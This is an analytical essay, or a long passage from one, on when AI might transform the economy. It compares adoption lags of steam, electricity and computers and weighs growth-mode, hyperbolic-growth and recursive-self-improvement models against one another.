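Firms that adopt a new technology may seem to become less productive before they become more so. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and write new software. This work is an investment, much like building a factory, but statisticians count the hours people spend on it and miss most of the asset those hours create.

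Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, it takes ten of them off production to redesign how everyone works. Then the ten return to production, and the new methods raise output to 115 units a year.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods made per year | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Value of new methods created per year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
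| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Productivity with the new methods counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

During the redesign, productivity seems to fall by 10 per cent, although the workers are producing as much as ever. Afterwards it seems to jump by 28 per cent, from 0.90 to 1.15, which overstates the gain. The firm spent 30 units' worth of work on the new methods, and if such an investment normally has to earn 20 per cent a year, 6 of the 15 extra units are just the return on it. The other 9 are a true rise in productivity. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

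Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of this hidden investment from the stock-market value of firms. When they included the part related to computer hardware and software, their estimate of American total-factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent higher than the official figure. The estimate relies on investors having valued these firms sensibly.

The J-curve gives AI's supporters a good explanation for disappointing statistics, but it may be too convenient, because a firm that wastes three years on a useless redesign shows the same dip as one that is about to prosper. David expected the changes needed to benefit from computers to take "decades, rather than years", but he also warned that firms can put resources into blind alleys and that a payoff is not assured. The theory also sets no limit on how long the dip can last. In the example, it lasts three years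 only because the redesign does.

### Hanson, Crawford, and Narayanan and Kapoor on AI

Robin Hanson applied this history to AI in his 2025 post "AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow". He thinks transformative AI will probably come eventually, though perhaps not before a falling population pauses innovation. He gives little weight to people's impression that AI is improving very fast, because the pace that matters to him is how fast people use it to change large parts of the economy. He also doubts that innovations take effect faster than they used to, since economic growth is no higher on average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because growth could stay the same if new technologies spread faster but each one mattered less.

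Of these writers, Hanson came closest to offering a bet. When a reader suggested a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, around 2030, he said he would bet that neither would go far outside its usual range. Nobody set odds or defined the usual range.

Crawford reached a similar conclusion in October 2024, but he expects a much bigger change eventually. He thinks AI might begin a new era, with economic growth above 10 per cent a year. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses AI will take decades. He points out that a technology's early effects can be the opposite of its later ones. Railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. Crawford gives no year, probability or bet. His forecast also combines two conflicting patterns, the slow spread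 of each technology, which suggests a later date, and the faster pace of each new era, which suggests an earlier one.

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. The essay *Lab vs. Life* goes through their reasoning and quotes much of it. They expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades", and describe four stages:

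1. *Invention*: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train a model.
2. *Innovation*: companies turn the methods into useful products.
3. *Adoption*: people and firms decide to use the products.
4. *Diffusion*: organisations, laws and habits change to fit them.

Each stage depends on the one before it, but earlier stages also depend on later ones, because developers often can't improve a product until people have used it and found its faults. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human in about three hours. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, which took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess, because mistakes can do serious harm and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. They give the example of a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in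 its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

They also doubt that people adopt technology faster than they used to. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI only a little. It assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Those figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, even using AI for half of all working hours would bring a one-off gain of about 12 per cent, unless people also changed how they worked.

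The argument is weakest for work that a computer can check by itself, such as software, which it can run and test thousands of times without a customer. *Lab vs. Life* raises this objection and also suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, so that firms wouldn't have to reorganise around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be checked, but neither has a deadline. They also don't test how long AI takes to spread, because AI could be a brilliant forecaster and still take thirty years to change the economy.

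Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also partly a recommendation. They want people to stay in charge of AI systems, and they expect market forces and regulation to ensure this. If companies handed control to AI systems sooner, the change could come faster than the two expect, even if their account of the other obstacles is right.

### From a lag to a date

David and Wright warned against using the dynamo to predict the future of computers. By one measure, computers were then spreading almost exactly as fast as electric motors had between 1899 and 1914. They thought this was more likely a coincidence than a result of the same causes. In their view, the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a boom would follow, let alone when. That depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had made yet.

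Even without that warning, the lags are too uncertain to give a date. The starting year for electricity could be even earlier than Edison's bulb, since *Computers, Growth, and Google* begins electricity's history with Werner von Siemens's dynamo in 1866. The table below uses an early and a late starting year for each technology.

| Technology | Early start | Late start | Economic effect | Lag in years |
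|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830 | 61–118 |
| Electricity | 1866, Siemens's dynamo | 1894, 1% of factory power | 1919 | 25–53 |
| Computers | 1946, the ENIAC computer | 1971, microprocessor | about 1995 | 24–49 |

If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the shortest of these lags would end in 2046 and the longest in 2140. "Decades" fairly describes most of this range, but it doesn't narrow the date to a particular decade.

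The lag before a technology paid off fell by more than half between steam and electricity, then hardly changed between electricity and computers, whichever starting years one uses. Kishtainy's hope that AI will pay off faster rests on comparing computers with steam. Comparing them with electricity would give it much less support.

The list also leaves out failures, because economists call something a general-purpose technology after it has changed the economy. They can't measure the lag of a technology that never had that effect.

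Suppose AI is a technology of the same kind as the other three, and its lag is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the four. Its lag then has a one-in-four chance of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest. So even someone who fully accepts the analogy, and uses the late starting years, should give a 25 per cent chance to an economic effect before 2046. If lags are getting shorter, the chance is higher.

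## The case that each transition comes faster than the last

Robin Hanson, who now expects AI to take decades to change the economy, made a very different kind of forecast in the late 1990s. He looked at the growth of the world economy over two million years instead of the spread of single technologies. On that scale, the gaps between major changes shrink enormously, so no fixed interval fits them. People lived by hunting and gathering for almost all of that time, by farming for several thousand years, and by industry for a few centuries at most.

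### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into growth modes, eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. Hanson started from a world output series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) and replaced its oldest population figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC. For nearly all of that time, nobody measured output. DeLong inferred it from population estimates, so most of the series is based on guesses about how many people were alive.

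Hanson fitted three exponential curves to the series, one for each mode. To combine an old economy of size x with a new one of size y, he used the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how sharp the changeover is. At a = 1 the two economies simply add up. A higher value means a quicker switch, and a value near zero means a very gradual one. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better technology.

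| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | over 9.2 doublings so far |

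The first row covers the growth of the largest animal brains, not an economy. Hanson included it as the process that came before human expansion. In the other rows, each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and was over a hundred times faster than the mode before it. For his forecast, he assumes the next mode will do roughly the same.

Two of industry's nine doublings in the last row come from a judgement by DeLong. He reckoned that about three quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per person since then by four.

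The date of 2020 for industry also looks odd. In the model, this is the year when the new economy overtakes the old one, and Hanson took it to mean that the world was still in the middle of a slow changeover and that growth would speed up further. When the two economies are the same size, total growth in the model is the average of their rates, or about 5.7 per cent a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), so it grew by about 3.7 per cent a year. DeLong's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

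Hanson also tried adding up four curves, which fitted almost as well. In that version, industry became dominant in 1903 and doubles output every 15 years, but the fit includes an extra mode from 1730 that doubles every 58 years and has no obvious meaning. So we can't tell from the data whether industry's own doubling time is 6 years or 15.

### From the modes to a date

Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by dividing industry's, 6.3 years, by each of the three earlier speed-ups, which gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The four-curve version gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years.

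He estimated when it will start by asking when industry will have produced as much growth as an earlier mode did. He measured this growth by total world output. In the three-curve version, he also measured it by the mode's own curve while that mode was dominant.

| What repeats | If industry matches an earlier economic mode | If industry matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output, three curves | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
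| Growth of the mode's own curve, three curves | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |
| Growth of world output, four curves | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |

Three of these dates had passed before he wrote, because industry had already grown by more than the modes he compared it with. Most of the others fall before 2100, so he estimated that a new mode would arrive within about a century. In one illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

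Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version forecast 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-curve version, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth and put industry's takeover at 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. In the final version of his paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and he had shortened his estimate of its doubling time from weeks to days.

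Hanson had reached a much later date by another method. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) put very fast growth "roughly another century and a half" away, or around 2150. He assumed that savers want a return about three percentage points above the growth of consumption per person. If growth became enormous, those three points would hardly matter, and total growth would nearly equal the return. Total growth was 13 per cent of the return in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. At the pace of 1905 to 1995, it would reach 100 per cent around 2155.

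Hanson also argues in the essay that no single technology is likely to make this happen sooner, because it would have to improve almost every kind of investment at once. Yet four days later, in a message called *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that a faster mode might come "within the next 50 years or so". His two methods gave dates about a century apart.

### Hyperbolic growth

Hanson's model has long periods of steady growth and a few jumps. In the rival hyperbolic model, growth speeds up all the time because a bigger economy grows faster. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case for this model in 1993, but the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted it to population in 1960. Roodman writes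 their equation as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, t is time, and s and B are constants. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, as in exponential growth. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Any B above zero has a strange consequence. Suppose B is 1 and the economy takes 100 years to double. It then grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. There is no last doubling, but all of them together take only 200 years, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With a smaller B the doublings shrink more slowly, but their total is still finite. The solution of the equation contains the date, T, explicitly:

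y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks towards zero and y grows without limit.

Roodman treats the singularity, where output becomes infinite, as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added a resource that economic activity uses up, output in the model soared and then collapsed to zero. He thinks the record may be evidence that the economy is less stable than it looks, but that we can't tell from it which direction the economy will go.

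Forecasters have fitted this model many times. Von Foerster's group chose Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite, evidently as a joke, and that date is now a few weeks away. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) used population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman improved the statistics by letting random shocks affect later growth, so that a plague, for example, could delay everything that followed. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55.

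| Fit | Data | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's group | Population over 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Hanson | Output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic data | 2042–2062 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

### Growth since 1960

Roodman's two fits to world output differ mainly in that one includes nineteen more years of data. Adding those years made the median date sixteen years later, because growth did not speed up as the model predicted. World output was high in the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but since 1960 it has moved steadily lower within that range.

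The equation shows why the predicted date keeps moving. The number of years left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3.7 per cent a year, that is about 50 years. If growth stays at 3.7 per cent, the answer will still be about 50 years next year, so the predicted date gets a year later every year. For a singularity in 2047, the world economy should already have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019.

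Population broke from the pattern even more clearly. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three periods of hyperbolic growth, the last from 1400 to 1950, and says population has since been moving to an unknown trajectory.

Roodman's defence in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is that growth has slowed before and each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. That is a fair reason not to rule out another burst, but it doesn't show that his model's date for the singularity is right. The fitted model gives odds of about 1 in 10^69 that the singularity never comes, but this assumes the model is correct, and Roodman says it leaves much out.

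### The quality of the ancient data

Both models depend on estimates for times when nobody counted people or output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets and found that the better ones fitted hyperbolic growth slightly worse, if anything, than the others. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and a single jump in growth explained the evidence at least as well.

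AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the main reply, accepted much of the criticism of the data. In the standard figures, the population grew faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but he agreed that a modest error could remove the difference. If there were about 200 million people in AD 1 and 400 million in 1500, the population doubled in 1,500 years. If there were actually 300 million in AD 1, doubling at that rate of growth would have taken about 3,600 years.

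Christiano disagreed that bad data favours jumps. A model with three separate exponential curves has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. He suspected that people believe in jumps mainly because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Another commenter found jumps more plausible because he could name specific causes for them. Christiano replied that a long enough list of causes would make growth look continuous again.

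Hanson and Christiano agreed more about farming. When most people forage, a small group of farmers can expand quickly without affecting the world total, and growth then jumps once farmers become a large share of humanity. Christiano knew of no equally simple reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. He also conceded that the slow growth of recent decades counts against continuous acceleration, but noted that Hanson's model did not predict it either.

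Garfinkel was testing the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). Evidence against that claim doesn't rule out a smaller positive B, such as Roodman's 0.55, which would still lead to a singularity. But the data are too poor to lend much support to the smaller figure either. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still considers acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

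### Davidson's argument from ignorance

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the long record to address a much less demanding question, whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. The steady 2 per cent growth in output per person in the richest countries suggests that it won't. Over 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up greatly, first passing 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

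The first of these tenfold increases took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shortened in the same proportion again, the third would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30 per cent in the 1940s, but it is still only about 3 per cent.

Davidson attributes the break to richer societies having fewer children from around 1880, so that higher output no longer led to more people and more ideas. He thinks AI could restart the process if machines did the work of the missing researchers. The date would then depend on when such machines exist, which we can't learn from the growth record.

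Davidson's argument from ignorance doesn't depend on this explanation. Growth has risen greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. This is a good answer to anyone who calls explosive growth impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely a rise is in any given decade. Davidson also considers it quite plausible that growth will stagnate. He gives more weight to the recent trend when forecasting the near future, and more to the long record when forecasting later in the century.

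In a survey he cites, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year to 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI.

### Additive growth

Recent evidence suggests that productivity growth may not even be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared an exponential model of total-factor productivity, in which it rises by the same percentage each year, with an additive model, in which it rises by the same amount. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones whose calculations on AI appeared earlier.)

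If American productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 per cent growth at first, but only 1.25 per cent after forty years, when productivity had doubled to 2, and 1 per cent after sixty. Jones and colleagues compared an additive model, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it rises by a constant percentage. When they fitted both to the years up to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019, the exponential model predicted far too much growth and the additive model was close. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they tested. Over ten years, the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

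This fits poorly with hyperbolic growth, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise as the economy gets bigger, and with Hanson's industrial mode, which should have a constant rate. The conflict is only partial, since total output also grows when people add capital or have more children, and productivity figures for the United States start only in 1890.

The additive model does include one sudden change, in the 1930s, when the yearly increase in American productivity began to rise. By 1950 it was more than three times as large as before. Neither model could have predicted this from earlier data. If growth speeds up mainly through breaks like this one, forecasters can't extend the trend to predict when the next one will come.

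### What two transitions can support

The two transitions between economic growth modes give us only two speed-ups to learn from. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Even if all three speed-ups come from the same distribution as the next one, the next has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three. With only the two economic speed-ups, the chance is one in three.

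The timing is even less certain. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings of world output and farming for 7.6. If we assume these numbers follow a bell curve, the usual 95 per cent prediction interval for industry runs from below zero, which is impossible, to about 23 doublings. Industry had passed 9 by 2000 and, at the pace of 2000 to 2019, would reach 23 around 2250. The calculation also assumes that another mode will come, and we can't infer that from two past transitions.

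The record supports giving some probability to another large increase in growth, since two have already happened. It also suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at a new, faster rate, which is how a new mode begins in Hanson's model. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. Such a sector would add about five percentage points to yearly growth once it made up a tenth of the economy. It would take roughly three to seven years to reach that share from one per cent, so anyone watching it would have a few years' warning.

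## The case that a tool which reasons breaks the pattern

A steam engine could not design a better steam engine, and an electric motor could not tell a factory owner where to put it. People had to work these things out, which took up much of the time before each technology paid off. Some writers expect AI to pay off sooner because it can do part of this work. They point to four differences from steam, electricity and computers:

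- *Research*: AI can help to invent new technologies, including better AI.
- *Reorganisation*: it can help firms redesign themselves around it.
- *Delivery*: it reaches people over networks and devices they already have.
- *Labour*: it may replace human work in general, whereas a power loom replaced only weaving.

Any of these could shorten the lag. Research could do more, because if better AI produces still better AI, progress might keep speeding up.

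### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues sort inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. A light bulb raises it only until everyone has one. A dynamo raises it for longer because it keeps improving and leads to other inventions, each of which gives growth another temporary boost. A microscope is a method of invention, a technology that makes research more productive. Other examples of methods of invention include the telescope, the printing press and the corporate laboratory.

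They find some evidence for all three. In field studies, generative AI made call-centre workers 14 per cent more productive and let programmers finish tasks almost 56 per cent faster. But a technology that raises productivity only once, as the light bulb did, could also produce results like these.

The best evidence that AI is a dynamo is that it keeps getting cheaper. Until 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. The price of a given amount of computing on Nvidia's graphics chips fell by about 24 per cent a year from 2007 to 2024. AI has also led to other inventions, such as more capable robots and simulated copies of production lines. The evidence was weakest on adoption, because few firms other than large corporations were using AI in 2025.

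As examples of AI working like a microscope, Baily and colleagues describe software that sharpens telescope images, finds patterns in huge collections of text and may replace some animal tests. Scientists made up 0.9 per cent of American workers but made 6.4 per cent of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. However, only 0.9 per cent of all requests were for tasks directly related to scientific discovery, so scientists mostly used Claude for other things.

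These figures show that researchers use AI, but not that they discover more with it. In early versions of their paper, Baily and colleagues cited a study in which AI seemed to substantially speed up the discovery of new materials. They dropped it after the study author's own institution questioned whether it was true, and wrote that the field still needed credible evidence. They also describe an early system that could supposedly produce a publishable paper for $15. When outside researchers tested it, coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments. AI has improved a lot since then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days.

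### AI as a method of invention

In 2019, before ChatGPT, the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern discussed machine learning as a possible method of invention. They noted that many kinds of research involve a laborious search in which every extra attempt is expensive. A metallurgist might have thousands of possible alloys but enough money to make and test only fifty. A program that predicts which alloys will be strong lets the metallurgist skip most of the failures. Researchers have used machine learning this way for alloys, and also to find a treatment for COVID-19.

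Economists often describe how research produces growth with this equation:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. λ is usually lower than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is positive, existing ideas make new ones easier to find. If φ is negative, new ideas become harder to find because people have already found the easy ones.

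A microscope raises c. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for λ and −1.4 for φ for the economy as a whole, and has research effort growing by 4 per cent a year. With those figures, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year in the long run. If a new instrument doubled c, growth would jump to 2.5 per cent, but new ideas would then become harder to find more quickly, and growth would be halfway back to its old rate after about 14 years. Technology would end up about a third more advanced than it would have been, but growing no faster than before. By this equation, a single microscope has the same kind of effect as a light bulb, only slower, and Baily and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting it to bring a sustained increase in growth.

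### When AI supplies the research effort

AI could also raise R, and raise it further as it improves. The simplest assumption is that research effort is proportional to existing ideas, so that R = k·A. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c·k^λ·A^(λ+φ−1). As ideas accumulate, growth speeds up if λ + φ is more than 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is less than 1. This is the same equation Roodman fitted to world output, with B equal to λ + φ − 1, so when λ + φ is more than 1 it also predicts infinite output on a definite date.

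For example, suppose λ is 0.75. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the growth rate rises by 19 per cent if φ is 0.5, falls by 16 per cent if φ is 0, and falls by about two thirds if φ is −1.4, the economy-wide figure. With that last value, AI that only kept pace with the rest of technology could not keep growth accelerating.

A tool that reasons could still cause an enormous burst of growth if research effort rose much faster than technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the number of effective researchers grew fivefold (per year, judging by the result) for a decade, technology would become about 50 times more advanced. That much progress would normally take more than 300 years. Whether research effort could grow that fast depends largely on AI research, where ideas may be easier to find.

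### Estimates for AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes φ as 1 − β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the condition λ + φ > 1 becomes λ/β > 1. This ratio can be estimated without measuring λ and φ separately, because during steady growth it equals the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

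Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024):

| Estimate | Kind of AI | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
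| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but one of the ranges include values below 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, the ratio stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way.

The table's ratio leaves out the tasks that AI still can't do. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, so AI has to both take over more of them and become more efficient. If it only becomes more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it only takes over more tasks, the same computers have to divide their time among more of them. Both happened fast enough in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against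 reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to existing ideas may also be too optimistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split this relationship into two steps: how much better software raises AI's capabilities, and how much greater capabilities help research. They measure capabilities with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which gaining one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficient software. They estimate that efficiency rises about one for one with research effort, so each point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent, too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they think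 the figure is rising.

### Compute and experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend a lot of time waiting for results.

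How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, better software may be enough to keep progress accelerating, but the limited data suggest it won't be if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They add that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can sometimes improve an existing model instead of training a new one.

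Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of its own development much more than others, which could produce short spurts of growth. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing needed to build a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The computing needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved step could save at most another 0.5 units.

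*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) suggests that too much automation could slow research down. In its model, researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas, with larger gains from combining very different ones. Automation encourages such combinations until AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks. After that, researchers turn back to safer combinations of similar ideas, and with enough automation, knowledge grows more slowly. These results come from a simulation with one particular set of assumptions, so the slowdown is only a possibility to watch for.

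Even if AI research accelerates, the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as making software more efficient, without improving nearly as much at other valuable work.

### Redesigning firms

American factories gained little from electricity until they had rearranged their machines and methods around it. AI could shorten this kind of reorganisation by studying how a firm works, proposing a better arrangement, writing the software and training the staff. When a reader suggested this to Robin Hanson in 2025, he replied that AI wasn't remotely up to the task and wouldn't be anytime soon. Part of his answer already looks outdated. According to Chan and colleagues, AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and writing software is a large part of reorganising a modern firm.

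A better objection is that firms often know what to change and still have good reasons to wait. The owner of the steam-driven factory in the earlier example kept it because making the product there cost 90 cents, compared with 95 cents in a new electric one, and expert advice would not have changed those costs.

People also have to learn when to rely on the new tool. Baily and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with AI got disappointing results because they couldn't judge how far to trust its answers. In another study, hospitals often couldn't justify adopting AI on financial grounds alone.

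Young firms can avoid some of this by organising themselves around AI from the start. Internet companies did so with machine learning, and other firms took almost ten years to begin catching up. If this happens again, AI's economic effect may depend on how quickly new firms replace old ones.

### Networks and devices already in place

The business researcher Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to take effect faster than steam or electricity did, because people can use it on the phones and computers they already own. Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors before anyone could use it. Generative AI also spreads over the internet, and people can use it by typing ordinary sentences.

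Hanson quotes this prediction in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* and objects that getting economic value from AI takes much more than language and an internet connection. He adds that many people who have tried found it quite hard. His objection seems right, though incomplete. Easy access removes the wait for the first use, but most of the gain from electricity came long after its first use.

Heavy use of AI also needs a lot of new infrastructure. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and Baily and colleagues cite forecasts of 6.7 to 12 per cent for 2028. Existing networks can handle questions from millions of people, but AI systems that run all day in every firm would need many more chips and power stations.

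### A substitute for labour in general

When a machine takes over one task, workers move to others, and those other tasks then limit how much the economy can produce. A machine that could do almost any work could take over those as well. Once it had learned a job, firms could also copy it instead of training a new worker for each position. This would remove a limit that steam, electricity and computers left in place, because none of them could increase the supply of workers.

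For this to happen, AI has to replace nearly everything, including physical work. Jones calculates that if machines replaced all cognitive labour, total output would rise by only 19 per cent, because the economy's other inputs would be as scarce as before. Baily and colleagues add that getting AI to human level on every task would probably divert resources from tasks where it could improve more easily to tasks that don't suit it.

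Hanson replies that people have heard this before. He counts four periods since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together. Three of them ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end soon. He joined an earlier boom himself, as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and says he gullibly believed the hype. When a reader argued that AI was different because it would be a cheap substitute for human brains, he answered that people had promised the same thing in each of the earlier booms.

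Baily and colleagues give the example of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1985 they were still far from this.

This record is a good reason to give the promise little weight. It is much weaker evidence about the machines, because current computers can hold a conversation and write a working program from a description, and Simon's couldn't. Hanson would need to show that the limits of current systems matter as much as the limits of Simon's did.

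### How much of a lag could AI remove?

Suppose an earlier technology took 40 years to pay off, and 60 per cent of that time went on work that AI can do ten times faster, such as research, design and programming. Those 24 years shrink to 2.4. The other 16 years stay as they are, so the new lag is about 18 years. In general,

new lag = old lag × (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the lag that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. The table applies this to a 40-year lag:

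| Share that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 years | 29 years | 28 years |
| 60% | 28 years | 18 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 22 years | 8 years | 4 years |

If AI can speed up 60 per cent of the delay, making that part instant rather than ten times as fast saves only about two more years. Raising the share to 90 per cent instead saves almost eleven. Beyond a certain point, how much of the delay AI can remove matters more than how clever it becomes, though people who disagree about its timetable often argue about cleverness.

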